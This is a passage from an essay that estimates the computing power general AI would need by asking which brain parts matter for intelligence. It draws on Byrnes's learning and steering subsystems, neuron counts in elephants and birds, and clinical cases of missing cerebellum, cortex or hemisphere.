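Genes begin to mark out areas of the cortex before the senses have much influence. The cortex starts as a layered sheet with common features throughout, and chemical gradients then give regions their identities, according to *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry*. Neural activity only partly directs the later formation of structures such as ocular dominance columns, strips of V1 that respond more strongly to one eye. Sharma and colleagues note that these columns can develop even without signals from the retina.

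Defenders of uniformity reply that areas can run one learning method with different settings and wiring. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, takes this view in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, first published in 2022 and revised in January 2026. He observes that the six-layered neocortex changes gradually into the three-layered allocortex. If the two ran unrelated methods, the tissue in between would have to run a mixture of both, which would probably be useless. A single method whose settings change gradually could work throughout.

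The reply is reasonable, but it makes the claim hard to test, because almost any difference can count as a setting. Byrnes suggests the standard that a researcher who fully understood one area of the neocortex would be well on the way to understanding every other area, but nobody understands any area that well. Neuroscientists have not agreed on whether the cortex has a standard circuit, and an attempt to survey them on uniformity failed. *Survey on cortical uniformity* reports that only 6 of the 135 experts contacted responded.

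Uniformity is also a poor reason for singling out the neocortex. The cerebellum is even more regular, and some researchers have proposed that it too performs one operation throughout. If a repeating structure were enough to show that tissue can produce general intelligence, it would show that the cerebellum can. The claim that the cortex's method is enough for general intelligence therefore needs other evidence, such as what people can do after losing other parts of the brain.

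If the argument is sound, it is mainly useful for calculating C, the compute needed for the cortex's contribution. Researchers could work out how much compute one area needs and scale up, as Carlsmith did from V1 and Kurzweil did from a single recogniser. Uniformity would also make it unlikely that some unstudied area needs vastly more computation per neuron than the rest, but it is not a reason to lower C.

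### Byrnes's learning and steering parts

Byrnes divides the brain into parts that "learn from scratch" and parts that don't. A part learns from scratch if its outputs are at first no more useful to the animal than random ones, and become useful only through learning during the animal's life. Genes still supply its learning rules and large-scale wiring, so it does not start as a blank slate. Similarly, an artificial network may start with random weights, but its designer chooses the architecture and training method.

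Steven Byrnes calls every part of the brain that learns from scratch the Learning Subsystem, and nearly everything else the Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume and includes much more than the cortex.

| Part | Structures |
|---|---|
| Learning | The whole cortex, including the neocortex, the hippocampus and part of the amygdala |
| Learning | The extended striatum, including the caudate, putamen, nucleus accumbens, lateral septum and another part of the amygdala |
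| Learning | The cerebellum |
| Steering | The hypothalamus and brainstem, with smaller structures such as the habenula, the pineal gland and parts of the pallidum |
| Not clearly in either | The thalamus and the rest of the pallidum |

The thalamus is hard to classify because, in Byrnes's view, one of its main functions is to help the cortex learn, but it also has others. He originally counted the thalamus and pallidum in the learning part of the brain, which then made up 96 per cent of the whole, but he removed them in 2024.

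According to Byrnes's *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), the steering part runs inborn reactions, such as shivering or vomiting, and sends the learning part signals that reward some outcomes and discourage others. Both parts need to process sensory information. For example, a mouse flees from an expanding dark shape overhead, which may be a bird. Genes can connect a detector for this shape in the brainstem directly to the circuit for running away, but they cannot do this with a detector in the visual cortex, because it is unpredictable which cortical neurons will learn to recognise the shape.

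As an argument about general AI, the division of labour has these steps:

1. The cortex, striatum and cerebellum learn from scratch, and the hypothalamus and brainstem do not.
2. The abilities that make human intelligence general, such as language, science and long-range planning, are learned.
3. Those abilities therefore reside in the learning part, although it acquires them under the influence of the steering part.
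4. An AI could match them with the same learning methods and a small selection of steering signals.

### Whether the cortex starts from scratch

If Byrnes is right, the steering part must produce any useful behaviour that a newborn has not had time to learn. He cites Blumberg and Adolph (2023), who argue that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over only gradually. But newborns' behaviour is hard to interpret. Many books report that babies imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue, but babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music. Newborns may also have learned something in the womb.

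He gives more weight to the wiring of the cerebellum's granule cells. He thinks that they mix incoming signals in many random combinations, and that later neurons learn which combinations are useful. The genome holds less than a gigabyte, or 8 × 10⁹ bits, and Byrnes puts the number of granule cells at 50 billion. Even if the genome did nothing else, it would have at most

(8 × 10⁹) / (50 × 10⁹) = 0.16 bits per granule cell,

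far too little to specify the connections of each one. If the connections are random, the neurons that receive the mixed signals cannot have inborn knowledge of what they mean. But the calculation rules out only a cell-by-cell plan. A short genetic rule can produce a great deal of orderly wiring, so the size of the genome does not show that the wiring is random.

*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026) offers newer evidence for the division between learning and steering parts of the brain. Whole-brain surveys of cell types have found the greatest variety of neurons in deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons but fewer types. The preprint proposes that learning parts grow by repeating the same modules and steering parts grow by adding specialised cells. We would expect this pattern if Byrnes's theory were right,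 but a cortex with a good deal of inborn knowledge might show it too, since the knowledge could lie in the connections.

Many researchers reject the idea that the cortex starts with nothing useful. Byrnes names evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, who hold that evolution built specialised mental modules. A commenter on his post asks why evolution would not prepare the visual cortex to detect edges, which have existed for as long as eyes have. The commenter adds that even animals raised with their eyelids closed have cortical neurons tuned to particular angles.

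Byrnes answers that evolution could not prepare neurons that receive randomly mixed signals. The commenter replies that connections between layers of the cortex are not random, and that neighbouring cells tend to carry similar signals anyway. The commenter's argument is more convincing for the sensory areas of the cortex, and Byrnes's for the cerebellum. The commenter accepted, though, that a program that learns from scratch might end up working much as the brain does.

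This dispute may affect the computation needed to train an AI more than the computing power needed to run it. Inborn structure gives an animal a head start, so a machine without it might need more training, but once trained it would not necessarily perform more operations per second.

### Why an AI would still need some steering

In *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins also divides the brain in two, but his parts are the neocortex and an "old brain" that supplies drives such as greed and self-preservation. He writes that the neocortex's model of the world "by itself has no goals or values". In Byrnes's paraphrase, the neocortex is like a map on a table, which does nothing until someone uses it. On this view, engineers could copy the neocortex and leave out the old brain's drives.

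Byrnes agrees that an AI can do without most human drives, but not that it can do without steering. A learning system that starts with random outputs and has no reason to prefer one result to another would not become intelligent. He thinks it would need at least:

- a drive like curiosity, so that it seeks out things it doesn't yet understand;
- perhaps a tendency to attend to people, language or technology, since a purely curious system might study patterns in clouds forever;
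- perhaps signals that help set up the learning network, such as telling different parts which errors to learn from.

The drives might be necessary only early in training. An AI that already understood the world could seek information because doing so had helped it reach other goals, even without an inborn drive to do so. Byrnes argues that general intelligence does not need drives such as hunger, pain, fear of spiders and social instincts. He points to people who lack some of the usual social instincts but can still learn science and carry out elaborate plans.

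Byrnes also finds a contradiction in Hawkins's book. Hawkins identifies "we" with the model in the neocortex, and says we are trying to build a better future that the old brain could ruin. But if that model has no goals, it cannot want a better future. Byrnes concludes that noble aims, like base ones, ultimately depend on the steering part. This criticism of Hawkins seems right, and Hawkins expects future machines to get goals from somewhere. The two disagree much more about the dangers of AI than about the hardware it needs.

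The signals on Byrnes's list should take little computation to produce. For instance, an ordinary speech classifier could provide the tendency to attend to language. But he doesn't know the full list, and some of the signals that set up the human cortex might be more complicated.

The learning part includes the striatum and cerebellum, so the argument supports a higher estimate of computing power than the cortex alone would need. Byrnes puts the cortex and striatum at about 80 per cent of the brain's volume and the cerebellum at about 10 per cent. If the whole brain needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and computation scales with volume, the learning part needs about 9 × 10¹⁴. Byrnes thinks an AI could also do without the cerebellum, because people have lived independently without one, which would lower the figure to 8 × 10¹⁴. If computation scales with the number of neurons instead, a learning part that includes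 the cerebellum needs almost the full 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, because the cortex and cerebellum together have 99 per cent of the brain's neurons.

### Counting cortical neurons across species

If the cortex is responsible for general intelligence, species with more cortical neurons should tend to be more intelligent, and extra neurons elsewhere should matter less. The argument from species goes:

1. Cognitive ability follows the number of cortical neurons more closely than the number of neurons in the whole brain.
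2. If neurons elsewhere contributed as much to cognition, animals with huge numbers of them would be correspondingly more able.
3. Those animals are not.
4. The cortex therefore accounts for most of the difference in general intelligence between species.

The elephant is the most striking case. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted the neurons in the brain of one adult male African elephant, using the method Azevedo and colleagues had used on human brains.

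| Region | African elephant, billions of neurons | Human, billions of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex | 5.6 | 16.3 |
| Cerebellum | 250.7 | 69.0 |
| Rest of brain | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Whole brain | 257.0 | 86 |

The elephant had three times as many neurons as a human, but 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum. Its cortex was more than twice as heavy as a human one but had only about a third as many neurons. If the total number of neurons determined intelligence, elephants should be far more intelligent than people.

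Herculano-Houzel had earlier proposed that cognitive ability depends on the total number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum. By that measure, elephants would rank above humans, with 256 billion neurons to our 85 billion. She and her colleagues instead took the elephant count as support for a link between cognitive ability and the number of cortical neurons alone. They may be right, but the elephant was already the evidence against the earlier hypothesis, so it is not an independent test of the new one.

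Most other mammals don't help show whether the cortex or the cerebellum matters more for intelligence, because species with more neurons in one usually have more in the other. Mammals have an average of 4.2 cerebellar neurons for each cortical one. The elephant has 44.8, perhaps because its cerebellum also processes signals from the trunk and from very low-pitched calls. The clearest evidence in mammals that the cerebellum matters less than the cortex therefore comes from a single elephant, and its species is unusual.

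Animal intelligence has no common scale. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* credits elephants with long-term memory but describes them as less able than chimpanzees to use tools and recognise themselves in mirrors. Any ranking of the two depends on which abilities researchers test and how well the tests suit an animal with a trunk instead of hands.

The elephant also creates a problem for estimates based on synapses. Its cortical grey matter weighs 1,430 grams, compared with Lennie's 475 grams for the human cortex. If elephants have as many synapses per cubic millimetre as Lennie assumed for people, and each gram takes up about one cubic centimetre, their cortex has

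1.43 × 10⁶ × 7 × 10⁸ ≈ 10¹⁵ synapses,

three times the human figure on the same basis. Nobody established the elephant's synapse density in this study, so the result is only illustrative. But if it is roughly right, and computation scales with synapses, the elephant's cortex could compute more than ours at similar firing rates. The amount of computation in the cortex would then be a poor guide to general intelligence. The species argument works best if neurons matter more than synapses, which is the opposite of what most estimates of the brain's computing power assume.

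### Birds without a layered neocortex

Crows and parrots do many things that people once thought only primates could do. Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to the term ‘bird brain’* (2016) lists making tools, working out cause and effect, and planning for future needs. Yet birds have no six-layered neocortex, and their last common ancestor with mammals lived about 300 million years ago.

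Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (2016), in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, counted neurons in 28 bird species and found that parrots and songbirds, a group that includes crows, have on average twice as many as primates with brains of the same mass. In parrots and crows, an unusually high proportion of these neurons are in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that corresponds to the cortex. A macaw has more neurons in its forebrain than a macaque, even though the macaw's brain is the size of a walnut and the macaque's is the size of a lemon.

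Birds therefore show that intelligence does not need a six-layered neocortex. Their pallium consists mostly of clusters of neurons instead of a continuous sheet of layers. Birds also weaken the argument from uniformity, because much of what the mammalian cortex does can be done without its repeating structure.

But birds fit quite well with a broader claim, that general intelligence is the work of the pallium. One region of the bird pallium, the nidopallium caudolaterale, functions much like the mammalian prefrontal cortex and is essential for controlling behaviour, according to *Recent developments in parrot cognition*. The same review cites a survey that found more innovation in birds with more pallial neurons. Parts of the pallium that handle sensory information also have layers and columns, as *NSF Workshop Report* notes, so its circuits may resemble those of the cortex more than its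 overall shape suggests.

Embryologists have reasons independent of this argument to match the neocortex with the pallium, so the claim can reasonably be made about the pallium instead. Byrnes already treats the whole cortex as the pallium and doesn't restrict his theory to six-layered tissue. Birds also make it easier than most mammals do to distinguish the pallium's contribution to intelligence from the cerebellum's. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports 1.6 pallial neurons for each cerebellar neuron in parrots, 0.7 in other non-songbirds, and 0.26 in mammals. Clever birds thus have many neurons in the pallium, where elephants have few.

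The bird comparison has limits too. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* argues that birds lack pyramidal neurons with long extensions and would need more neurons to perform the same computation. If so, equal neuron counts don't imply equal computing power. Parrots also have an enlarged midbrain structure that links the forebrain to the cerebellum, so their intelligence may depend on more than the pallium. Herculano-Houzel, a senior author of the bird study, acknowledged that nobody had firmly established the relationship between neuron count and intelligence.

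Even a perfect correlation would not show that the cortex is sufficient for general intelligence, because every bird and mammal in these comparisons also has a working thalamus, striatum and brainstem. Comparing species can suggest which part of the brain makes one animal more intelligent than another, but not which parts an intelligent machine could leave out.

If the species argument is sound, and neuron count also determines the compute required, the argument supports a fivefold reduction, the largest of the three. But if cerebellar neurons need much less computation than cortical ones, they could be numerous and still add little to an elephant's intelligence or to the whole-brain estimate, so leaving them out would reduce the estimate only slightly.

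## What happens to thinking when parts of the brain are missing

People born without part of the brain, or who lost part of it later, offer a more direct test of what thinking requires than comparisons between species. If someone reasons normally without a particular brain structure, general intelligence does not require it. Poor reasoning after an injury is harder to interpret, since epilepsy, swelling, drugs or damage elsewhere may be the cause.

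### People born without a cerebellum

*A new case of complete primary cerebellar agenesis* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) describes a woman of 24 who went to hospital with dizziness and nausea. Scans showed no cerebellar tissue, only fluid where her cerebellum should have been. She could not stand unaided until she was 4 or walk until she was 7, and her speech was unintelligible until she was 6. As an adult she walked unsteadily and slurred her words, but she understood and used words normally, and she was married with a daughter. The doctors judged her intellectual impairment mild. She had never gone to school, so the missing cerebellum may not explain all of the impairment.

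Yu and colleagues found eight earlier reports of living patients. Of the nine patients in all, three had normal mental development and only one had a completely normal neurological examination. *Two Curious Cases of Complete Cerebellar Agenesis* (Leck and Pickett, 2021) describes two more, a 55-year-old accountant who learned that she had no cerebellum after seeing doctors about back pain, and a 70-year-old retired mechanic whose mother had taken him out of school after the fifth grade. Both had had poor balance all their lives. Leck and Pickett report no results from formal tests of reasoning, but the woman's career in accountancy is fair evidence of ordinary intelligence.

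Other patients have much greater difficulties. *Clinical and MRI findings of cerebellar agenesis in two living adult patients* (2016) describes two people who each had only a small remnant of cerebellum, a man of 61 with severe cognitive impairment and a woman of 26 with mild impairment. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants* (Costanzo, Zanni and colleagues, 2022) reviews cases ranging from a man of 22 with typical mental development to people with serious problems in planning, memory and spatial reasoning.

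Part of the variation probably comes from other malformations, which often accompany a missing cerebellum. Costanzo and colleagues spent ten years following a girl who lacked most of her cerebellum but also had an abnormally folded cortex, epilepsy, and two rare variants of a gene linked to cognitive and psychiatric problems. At 5 her intellectual impairment was mild. By 11 her verbal memory had declined, and by 15 her everyday skills and psychiatric symptoms were much worse, though she cooperated too little at that age to complete the full set of tests. Because of her other conditions, it is impossible to tell how much of the decline was due to the cerebellum.

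The published cases are not a representative sample either. Many babies with the condition die young, and people with few symptoms may never have a scan. But even a few people with normal minds are enough to show that general intelligence does not strictly need a cerebellum, as long as their doctors tested them thoroughly.

### Damage to an adult cerebellum

Adults who lose part of a working cerebellum often think less well. In 1998 Schmahmann and Sherman examined 20 patients with various diseases that affected only the cerebellum. According to *Schmahmann’s syndrome*, they found a typical pattern of poor planning, trouble switching between tasks, and weaker abstract reasoning, working memory, verbal fluency and spatial thinking. Neurologists call this the cerebellar cognitive affective syndrome. A task force's review, *The Cerebellar Cognitive Affective/Schmahmann Syndrome*, also lists changes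 in emotion and language.

*Cognitive Dysfunction following Cerebellar Stroke* cites a finding that about 64 per cent of patients developed cognitive impairment after a cerebellar stroke and 24 per cent met the criteria for dementia. But *Recent Advances in the Treatment of Cerebellar Disorders* describes the syndrome as subtle in adults, and reports Schmahmann's suggestion that patients can partly make up for the loss by giving conscious attention to things they used to do automatically.

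Timing may explain why a cerebellar stroke can do more harm than never having had a cerebellum. An adult's cortex has worked with cerebellar signals for decades, and a stroke removes them in minutes. A child who never had the signals can learn other ways of doing the same things, though perhaps slowly, as with the woman who first walked at 7. But Costanzo and colleagues mention two children with almost no cerebellum who had obsessive rituals, difficulty with social cues and poor abstract reasoning. Leck and Pickett cite a study in which people born with malformed cerebellums had much the same pattern of difficulties as adults with cerebellar injuries.

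The cerebellum therefore seems to help with thinking without being essential to it.

### Living with half a cortex

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by removing one cerebral hemisphere (hemispherectomy) or by cutting its connections to the rest of the brain and leaving much of it in place (hemispherotomy). When they remove the whole hemisphere, they often take the subcortical structures on that side too.

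Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults*, studied six adults who had undergone such surgery between the ages of 3 months and 11 years. Their verbal comprehension scores ranged from 91 to 118, with an average of about 106. Their scores for perceptual organisation, which covers tasks such as arranging shapes, ranged from 72 to 95, with an average of about 85. On both scales, the average person scores 100 and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Brain scans showed the usual networks of cortical regions in the remaining hemisphere. The regions within each network were as closely linked as in other people, but the links between different networks were unusually strong.

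The researchers chose these six because they functioned well. *Determinants of intellectual and developmental outcomes in a multicenter pediatric hemispherotomy cohort*, by Ramantani, Cserpan and colleagues, gives a more typical picture. Of the 296 children and adolescents they followed, only 11 per cent had an IQ or developmental score above 85, compared with about 84 per cent of the general population, and 51 per cent scored below 55. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, by Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), lists IQs for 22 people who had had the operation. These range from 47 to 102, with a median of 77, and only two are above 85.

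These patients had usually been ill for years, so their low scores don't show that half a cortex is too little for normal intelligence. Ramantani and colleagues found worse outcomes in children who had abnormalities in the remaining hemisphere, whose epilepsy began early, or who stayed on medication. The surgery itself may do little harm. *Hemihydranencephaly*, an article about people born with only one hemisphere, cites a study by Pulsifer and colleagues of 71 children whose cognitive performance changed little after the operation. The diseased hemisphere was probably contributing little by the time of surgery. The article concludes that one hemisphere with an intact brainstem is enough for higher cognition to develop.

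One side of the brain can take over much of the other's role in language. *Language after Hemispherotomy in Rasmussen Syndrome* (Varadkar and Tisdall, 2016) describes six children who lost the left hemisphere, which normally handles most language, between the ages of 4 and 8. Their verbal comprehension returned to normal over three to eight years, but they remained weak at judging grammar and repeating words.

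The remaining hemisphere has limited room, however. Neuropsychologists call it "crowding" when language survives at the expense of other abilities. Bisten, Grün and colleagues (2025), in *Structural White Matter Correlates of the Crowding Effect*, counted a patient as crowded if verbal IQ exceeded non-verbal IQ by at least 10 points. The crowded patients had typical scores of 85.5 for verbal IQ and 64.5 for non-verbal IQ, while the others had 71.5 and 73.5. The two scores add up to nearly the same total in each group, as they would if a fixed capacity were shared out differently. This is only a hint, because the researchers grouped the patients by the gap between their scores.

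A study of reading and face recognition also found impairment. Most people rely more on the left hemisphere for words and the right for faces. Patients with only one hemisphere could recognise both, but Neuroscience News' *Word and Face Recognition Can Be Adequately Supported With Half a Brain* quotes the researchers' conclusion that one hemisphere is "suboptimal" for the job. In Pitt Med's *Overheard*, the team puts accuracy at about 80 per cent whichever side remained. This does not mean the patients kept 80 per cent of normal ability, because a person could get half the answers right by guessing on a test with two possible answers.

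Tests can miss everyday problems too. *Reorganization of the Social Brain in Individuals* (Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues, 2021) describes four adults who had lost a hemisphere. The three who had lost the right one had an average IQ of 94. All four had finished high school and seemed socially at ease with the researchers, but they all described some difficulties in daily life, such as having few friends or misreading gestures and expressions.

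Most of these people had years of childhood to adapt. But Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, describe a man who lost most of one hemisphere to a severe stroke in adulthood and was functioning well six years later.

If half a cortex can support normal verbal intelligence, an estimate for the whole cortex is higher than such intelligence needs. If the cortex's share is 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, half would be 2.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. But nobody measured how much computation the remaining hemisphere performed, and it might do more than half the work of a normal cortex.

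### Claims of normal minds with almost no cortex

In hydrocephalus, fluid builds up in the ventricles, the brain's internal cavities, and pushes the surrounding tissue outwards. The paediatrician John Lorber claimed that some people with this condition had normal minds and very little brain. *Long-term memory*, which accepts his claims, reports that he studied 600 people whose ventricles had remained enlarged. Fluid filled 95 per cent of the skull in 60 of them, and half of those 60 had above-average IQs. One was a student with a first-class degree in mathematics, an IQ of 126, and about a millimetre of tissue where most people have 4.5 centimetres.

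In any ordinary group, about half the people have above-average IQs, so Lorber's figures imply that losing nearly all of the brain makes no difference to intelligence. That would conflict with the effects of strokes and head injuries.

A more likely explanation is that most of the tissue was still there. Slow pressure can flatten the cortex against the skull without killing its neurons, and a scan that shows a thin layer does not count the cells in it. But flattening cannot explain a layer only a millimetre thick, because brain tissue is mostly water and hardly shrinks under pressure. A skull that holds 1,400 cubic centimetres has an inner surface of about 600 square centimetres. If the cortex has its usual volume of about 475 cubic centimetres, spreading it evenly over that surface gives a thickness of

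475 / 600 ≈ 0.8 centimetres.

So either the student had lost most of his cortex, or the layer was several times thicker than Lorber thought, at least in places. Lorber said he could not tell whether the student's brain weighed 50 grams or 150, so his measurements were too rough to show which is true. People who lose much less cortex as adults fare badly, so a measurement error is more plausible.

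In the other famous case, Feuillet and colleagues (2007) described a 44-year-old French civil servant, married with two children, whose ventricles filled most of his skull. His IQ was 75, lower than about 95 per cent of people's, so his case does not show that hydrocephalus can leave intelligence unaffected.

Hydrocephalus generally affects thinking. *Processing Speed and Time since Diagnosis Predict Adaptive Functioning Measured with WeeFIM* notes that children with the condition do worse on intelligence tests than healthy children, and worse than children with the same underlying disease but no hydrocephalus. According to *The relationship between ventricular dilatation, neuropathological and neurobehavioural changes in hydrocephalic rats*, some of the harm seems to come from damage to the long fibres next to the ventricles, and earlier studies disagree on how closely ventricle size matches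 the loss of ability. Darie, Pitteri and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Does ventriculomegaly correlate with intelligence and cognition?* that objective data were still lacking for adults with long-standing enlarged ventricles. These cases cannot support an estimate of how little cortex a person needs.

### An intact cortex without the structures beneath it

The cortex depends on signals from the brainstem to stay awake, so a small injury to the upper brainstem can put a person into a coma even if the cortex is undamaged. An injury to the front of the pons, the middle part of the brainstem, can block the brain's commands to the muscles and paralyze nearly the whole body, but leave the person awake and able to think. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor with this "locked-in syndrome", dictated a book by blinking one eye.

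Damage to the central thalamus on both sides can also leave a person drowsy or unresponsive. Schiff and colleagues (2007) implanted electrodes there in a man who had been minimally conscious for six years after a head injury. When they stimulated it with regular electrical pulses, he became more alert, controlled his limbs better and could eat by mouth again. Regular pulses carry very little information, so part of what he lacked may have been a simple signal. But the thalamus also relays detailed information from the senses and between cortical areas, which such pulses could not replace.

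Hemispherotomy disconnects one hemisphere but leaves it alive in the skull. Bauer and colleagues examined eight such hemispheres and found activity in the default-mode network, regions that are active when people remember or daydream. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* reports similar results for two children. A computer program that compared the activity with scans of patients who had disorders of consciousness rated the disconnected hemispheres at a lower level of consciousness. The tissue was diseased and had a poor blood supply, so these results don't show what a healthy isolated cortex would do. But organised activity in the cortex doesn't by itself establish that any thinking is taking place.

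The hippocampus is needed for remembering events. In 1953 a surgeon treated Henry Molaison's epilepsy by removing most of the hippocampus and some nearby tissue on both sides. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of what happened to him, yet Scoville and Milner (1957) reported that his IQ after the operation was 112. He could follow a conversation and solve problems as long as he didn't have to remember much for long.

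The patient H.M. had already learned most of what he knew before surgeons removed much of his hippocampus. But Vargha-Khadem and colleagues (1997) described three young people whose hippocampus was damaged in childhood, in one case around birth. They remembered daily events very poorly, yet they attended mainstream schools and learned to read, write, and recall a fair amount of general knowledge. Even so, general AI would have to carry out research projects that take months, and a person who forgets yesterday's work could not do that.

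The basal ganglia help select which action to take. In Parkinson's disease, the midbrain cells that supply them with dopamine die, and people have trouble starting movements they know how to make. Laplane and colleagues (1989) described patients with damage to the basal ganglia on both sides who would sit for hours doing nothing and sometimes reported having no thoughts at all. These patients could still carry out complicated mental tasks when someone prompted them, which suggests that they could reason but had lost the ability to start reasoning without outside help.

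### Children born without most of their cortex

In hydranencephaly, a baby is born with all or nearly all of the cerebral hemispheres missing and a sac of fluid in their place. The midbrain is usually spared (Pavone, Praticò and colleagues, 2014, *Hydranencephaly*).

The neuroscientist Björn Merker (2007), quoted in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, joined an internet group for the parents and carers of such children and read more than 26,000 of the group's messages. He also spent a week with five families and filmed their children, who were between 10 months and 5 years old. He reported that the children were awake and responsive. They smiled and laughed, cried when upset, and preferred particular toys, tunes and people. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* also cites reports that such children react differently to their main carer and to strangers.

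Merker argued that the midbrain can support a basic form of consciousness without a cortex. On his account, which *The search for invertebrate consciousness* summarises, the midbrain combines information from the senses to guide an animal's movements. *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits* agrees, citing animals that keep their emotional behaviour after researchers remove the neocortex. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* rejects the argument and defends the more common view that people need a cortex to have experiences.

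The children's abilities affect the estimate of computing power, but whether they are conscious does not, because Carlsmith's definition of a task leaves consciousness out. They can recognise people, have preferences and learn some of what to expect, but they do not learn to speak or make elaborate plans, and they depend on carers for their survival. The structures beneath the cortex therefore cannot produce general intelligence on their own.

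Merker's evidence has limits. Parents may read too much into a child's smile, and a week of observation is not a controlled test. Some of the children may also have had remnants of cortex that helped them. Conversely, many have other illnesses, so the missing cortex may not explain everything they cannot do. But no one has reported a child with this condition who learned to reason and talk, whereas people have done both without a cerebellum or with only one hemisphere.

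### What it would cost to replace a missing part

A structure can be essential to a living brain and still add little to the computing power a machine needs. A computer's clock, similarly, sends a regular pulse that times each of the processor's steps. The processor stops without the clock, but the clock does almost none of the arithmetic.

An AI program seems not to need an equivalent of the brainstem's waking signal, because it runs when someone starts it. One input to the basal ganglia seems easy to replace. The drug levodopa raises the amount of dopamine in the brain and often helps people with Parkinson's disease move again, although a pill cannot supply signals timed to each action. However, the drug works on basal ganglia that are still mostly intact, so it doesn't show that a machine could do without something that selects actions, as they do.

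A machine would also need some way to choose what to do next and to remember what it has done. Whether engineers could provide these with less arithmetic than the basal ganglia and hippocampus use is unknown, but the question has little effect on the total. Everything outside the cortex and cerebellum has about 0.7 billion neurons, so a program that copied all of it as faithfully as the cortex would need only

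0.7 / 16.3 ≈ 4 per cent

more computation than one that copied the cortex. The count misses some neurons, but even three times as many would add just 13 per cent. The hippocampus is already in the cortical figure. Only the cerebellum could raise the total substantially, and only in an estimate based on neurons instead of synapses.

People born without a cerebellum are the best evidence that a machine could do without one, though the stroke patients give reason to expect that it would lose some ability. The coma and Parkinson's cases involve parts that a brain needs, but a machine might be able to supply their signals with little computation. Children with hydranencephaly show that the work of the cortex is much harder to replace.

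None of these cases shows that a cortex could become intelligent without signals from the structures beneath it. Even the people who grew up with one hemisphere had a brainstem, and a thalamus and basal ganglia on at least one side, which could guide learning the way Byrnes's steering part does. The most direct test would be a child whose cortex developed without a working brainstem, but such a child couldn't survive, because the brainstem controls breathing.

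## How much brain activity regulates the body

The brain regulates breathing, blood pressure, temperature, digestion, hormone levels and sleep, none of which a computer needs. An estimate of the whole brain's computing power might therefore be much higher than an AI needs.

People make three different claims about this, and it is easy to slide from one to another:

1. Whole-brain estimates are too high, because much of the brain's activity regulates the body.
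2. Engineers cannot leave regulation out, because thinking depends on it.
3. The cortex itself helps to regulate the body, so an estimate for the cortex is not an estimate for thinking alone.

Forecasters tend to make only a mild version of the claim that estimates are too high. Steven Byrnes, in *thoughts on hardware compute requirements for agi*, gives smell as an example of processing that general AI could do without, and guesses that leaving out all such processing would save "a factor of 2 or something". Smell is a sense, so his factor of two covers more than bodily regulation. Carlsmith doubts that leaving out parts of the brain would change the estimate by even a factor of ten. He would also find it surprising if evolution had kept large, resource-intensive parts that no task requires. People who compare animals make stronger versions of the claim, arguing that a big body takes up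 a lot of the brain. The neurologist Antonio Damasio is the best-known defender of the claim that thinking depends on bodily regulation, and the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett is the best-known defender of the claim that the cortex regulates the body.

Carlsmith's definition of a task already excludes anything peculiar to the brain's biology, which presumably covers keeping a heart beating. But his estimate includes every synapse in the brain, whatever it does, so the share that regulates the body can be deducted.

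### The structures that keep the body running

The hypothalamus and brainstem do most of the moment-to-moment regulation. Both belong to the "rest of brain" in the regional counts, which has under 1 per cent of the brain's neurons and 8 per cent of its mass. Deducting all of it from a whole-brain figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s leaves

10¹⁵ × (1 − 0.008) ≈ 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

if computation scales with neurons, or

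10¹⁵ × (1 − 0.08) = 9.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

if it scales with mass. Both figures deduct too much, because this region also includes the thalamus and basal ganglia, which do a great deal besides running the body. The neuron count is too low, partly because it leaves out the medulla, but even three times as many neurons would be only 2.4 per cent of the total.

For these structures to do half of the brain's computation, each of their 0.7 billion neurons would have to do about 120 times as much as the average neuron among the other 85.3 billion. Some brainstem neurons fire steadily day and night, but nothing suggests a difference that large.

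Basic regulation of the body does not need the cortex either. Many children with hydranencephaly, who are born without most of their cortex, breathe on their own and sleep and wake, although some cannot keep a steady body temperature.

### Upkeep is not regulation

People overestimate how much of the brain regulates the body partly because they confuse regulation with the upkeep of the brain's own cells. Like every cell in the body, neurons make proteins, replace worn-out membrane and maintain their internal chemistry, but this upkeep doesn't control anything outside the cell.

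David Attwell and Simon Laughlin (2001) worked out how rodent grey matter uses its signalling energy. They attributed 47 per cent to spikes, 34 per cent to the effects of the neurotransmitter glutamate on receiving neurons, 13 per cent to resting voltages, and most of the rest to releasing and recycling glutamate. They concluded that signalling uses a large fraction of the brain's total energy and upkeep uses the remainder.

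Lennie's budget for the human cortex gives a very different picture. Restoring the balance of sodium and potassium after spikes takes

(3.9 × 10²⁰) / (3.4 × 10²¹) ≈ 11 per cent

of the cortex's energy. The main reason for the difference is the firing rate. Attwell and Laughlin assumed 4 spikes per second, compared with Lennie's 0.16.

This disagreement hardly affects how much computation to subtract for regulating the body. Estimates that multiply the number of synapses by the rate of spikes don't count cell upkeep, such as making proteins, so there is no upkeep to subtract. Upkeep matters only in estimates that start from the brain's power consumption, such as those based on the minimum energy needed to erase a bit.

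### What the brain does at rest

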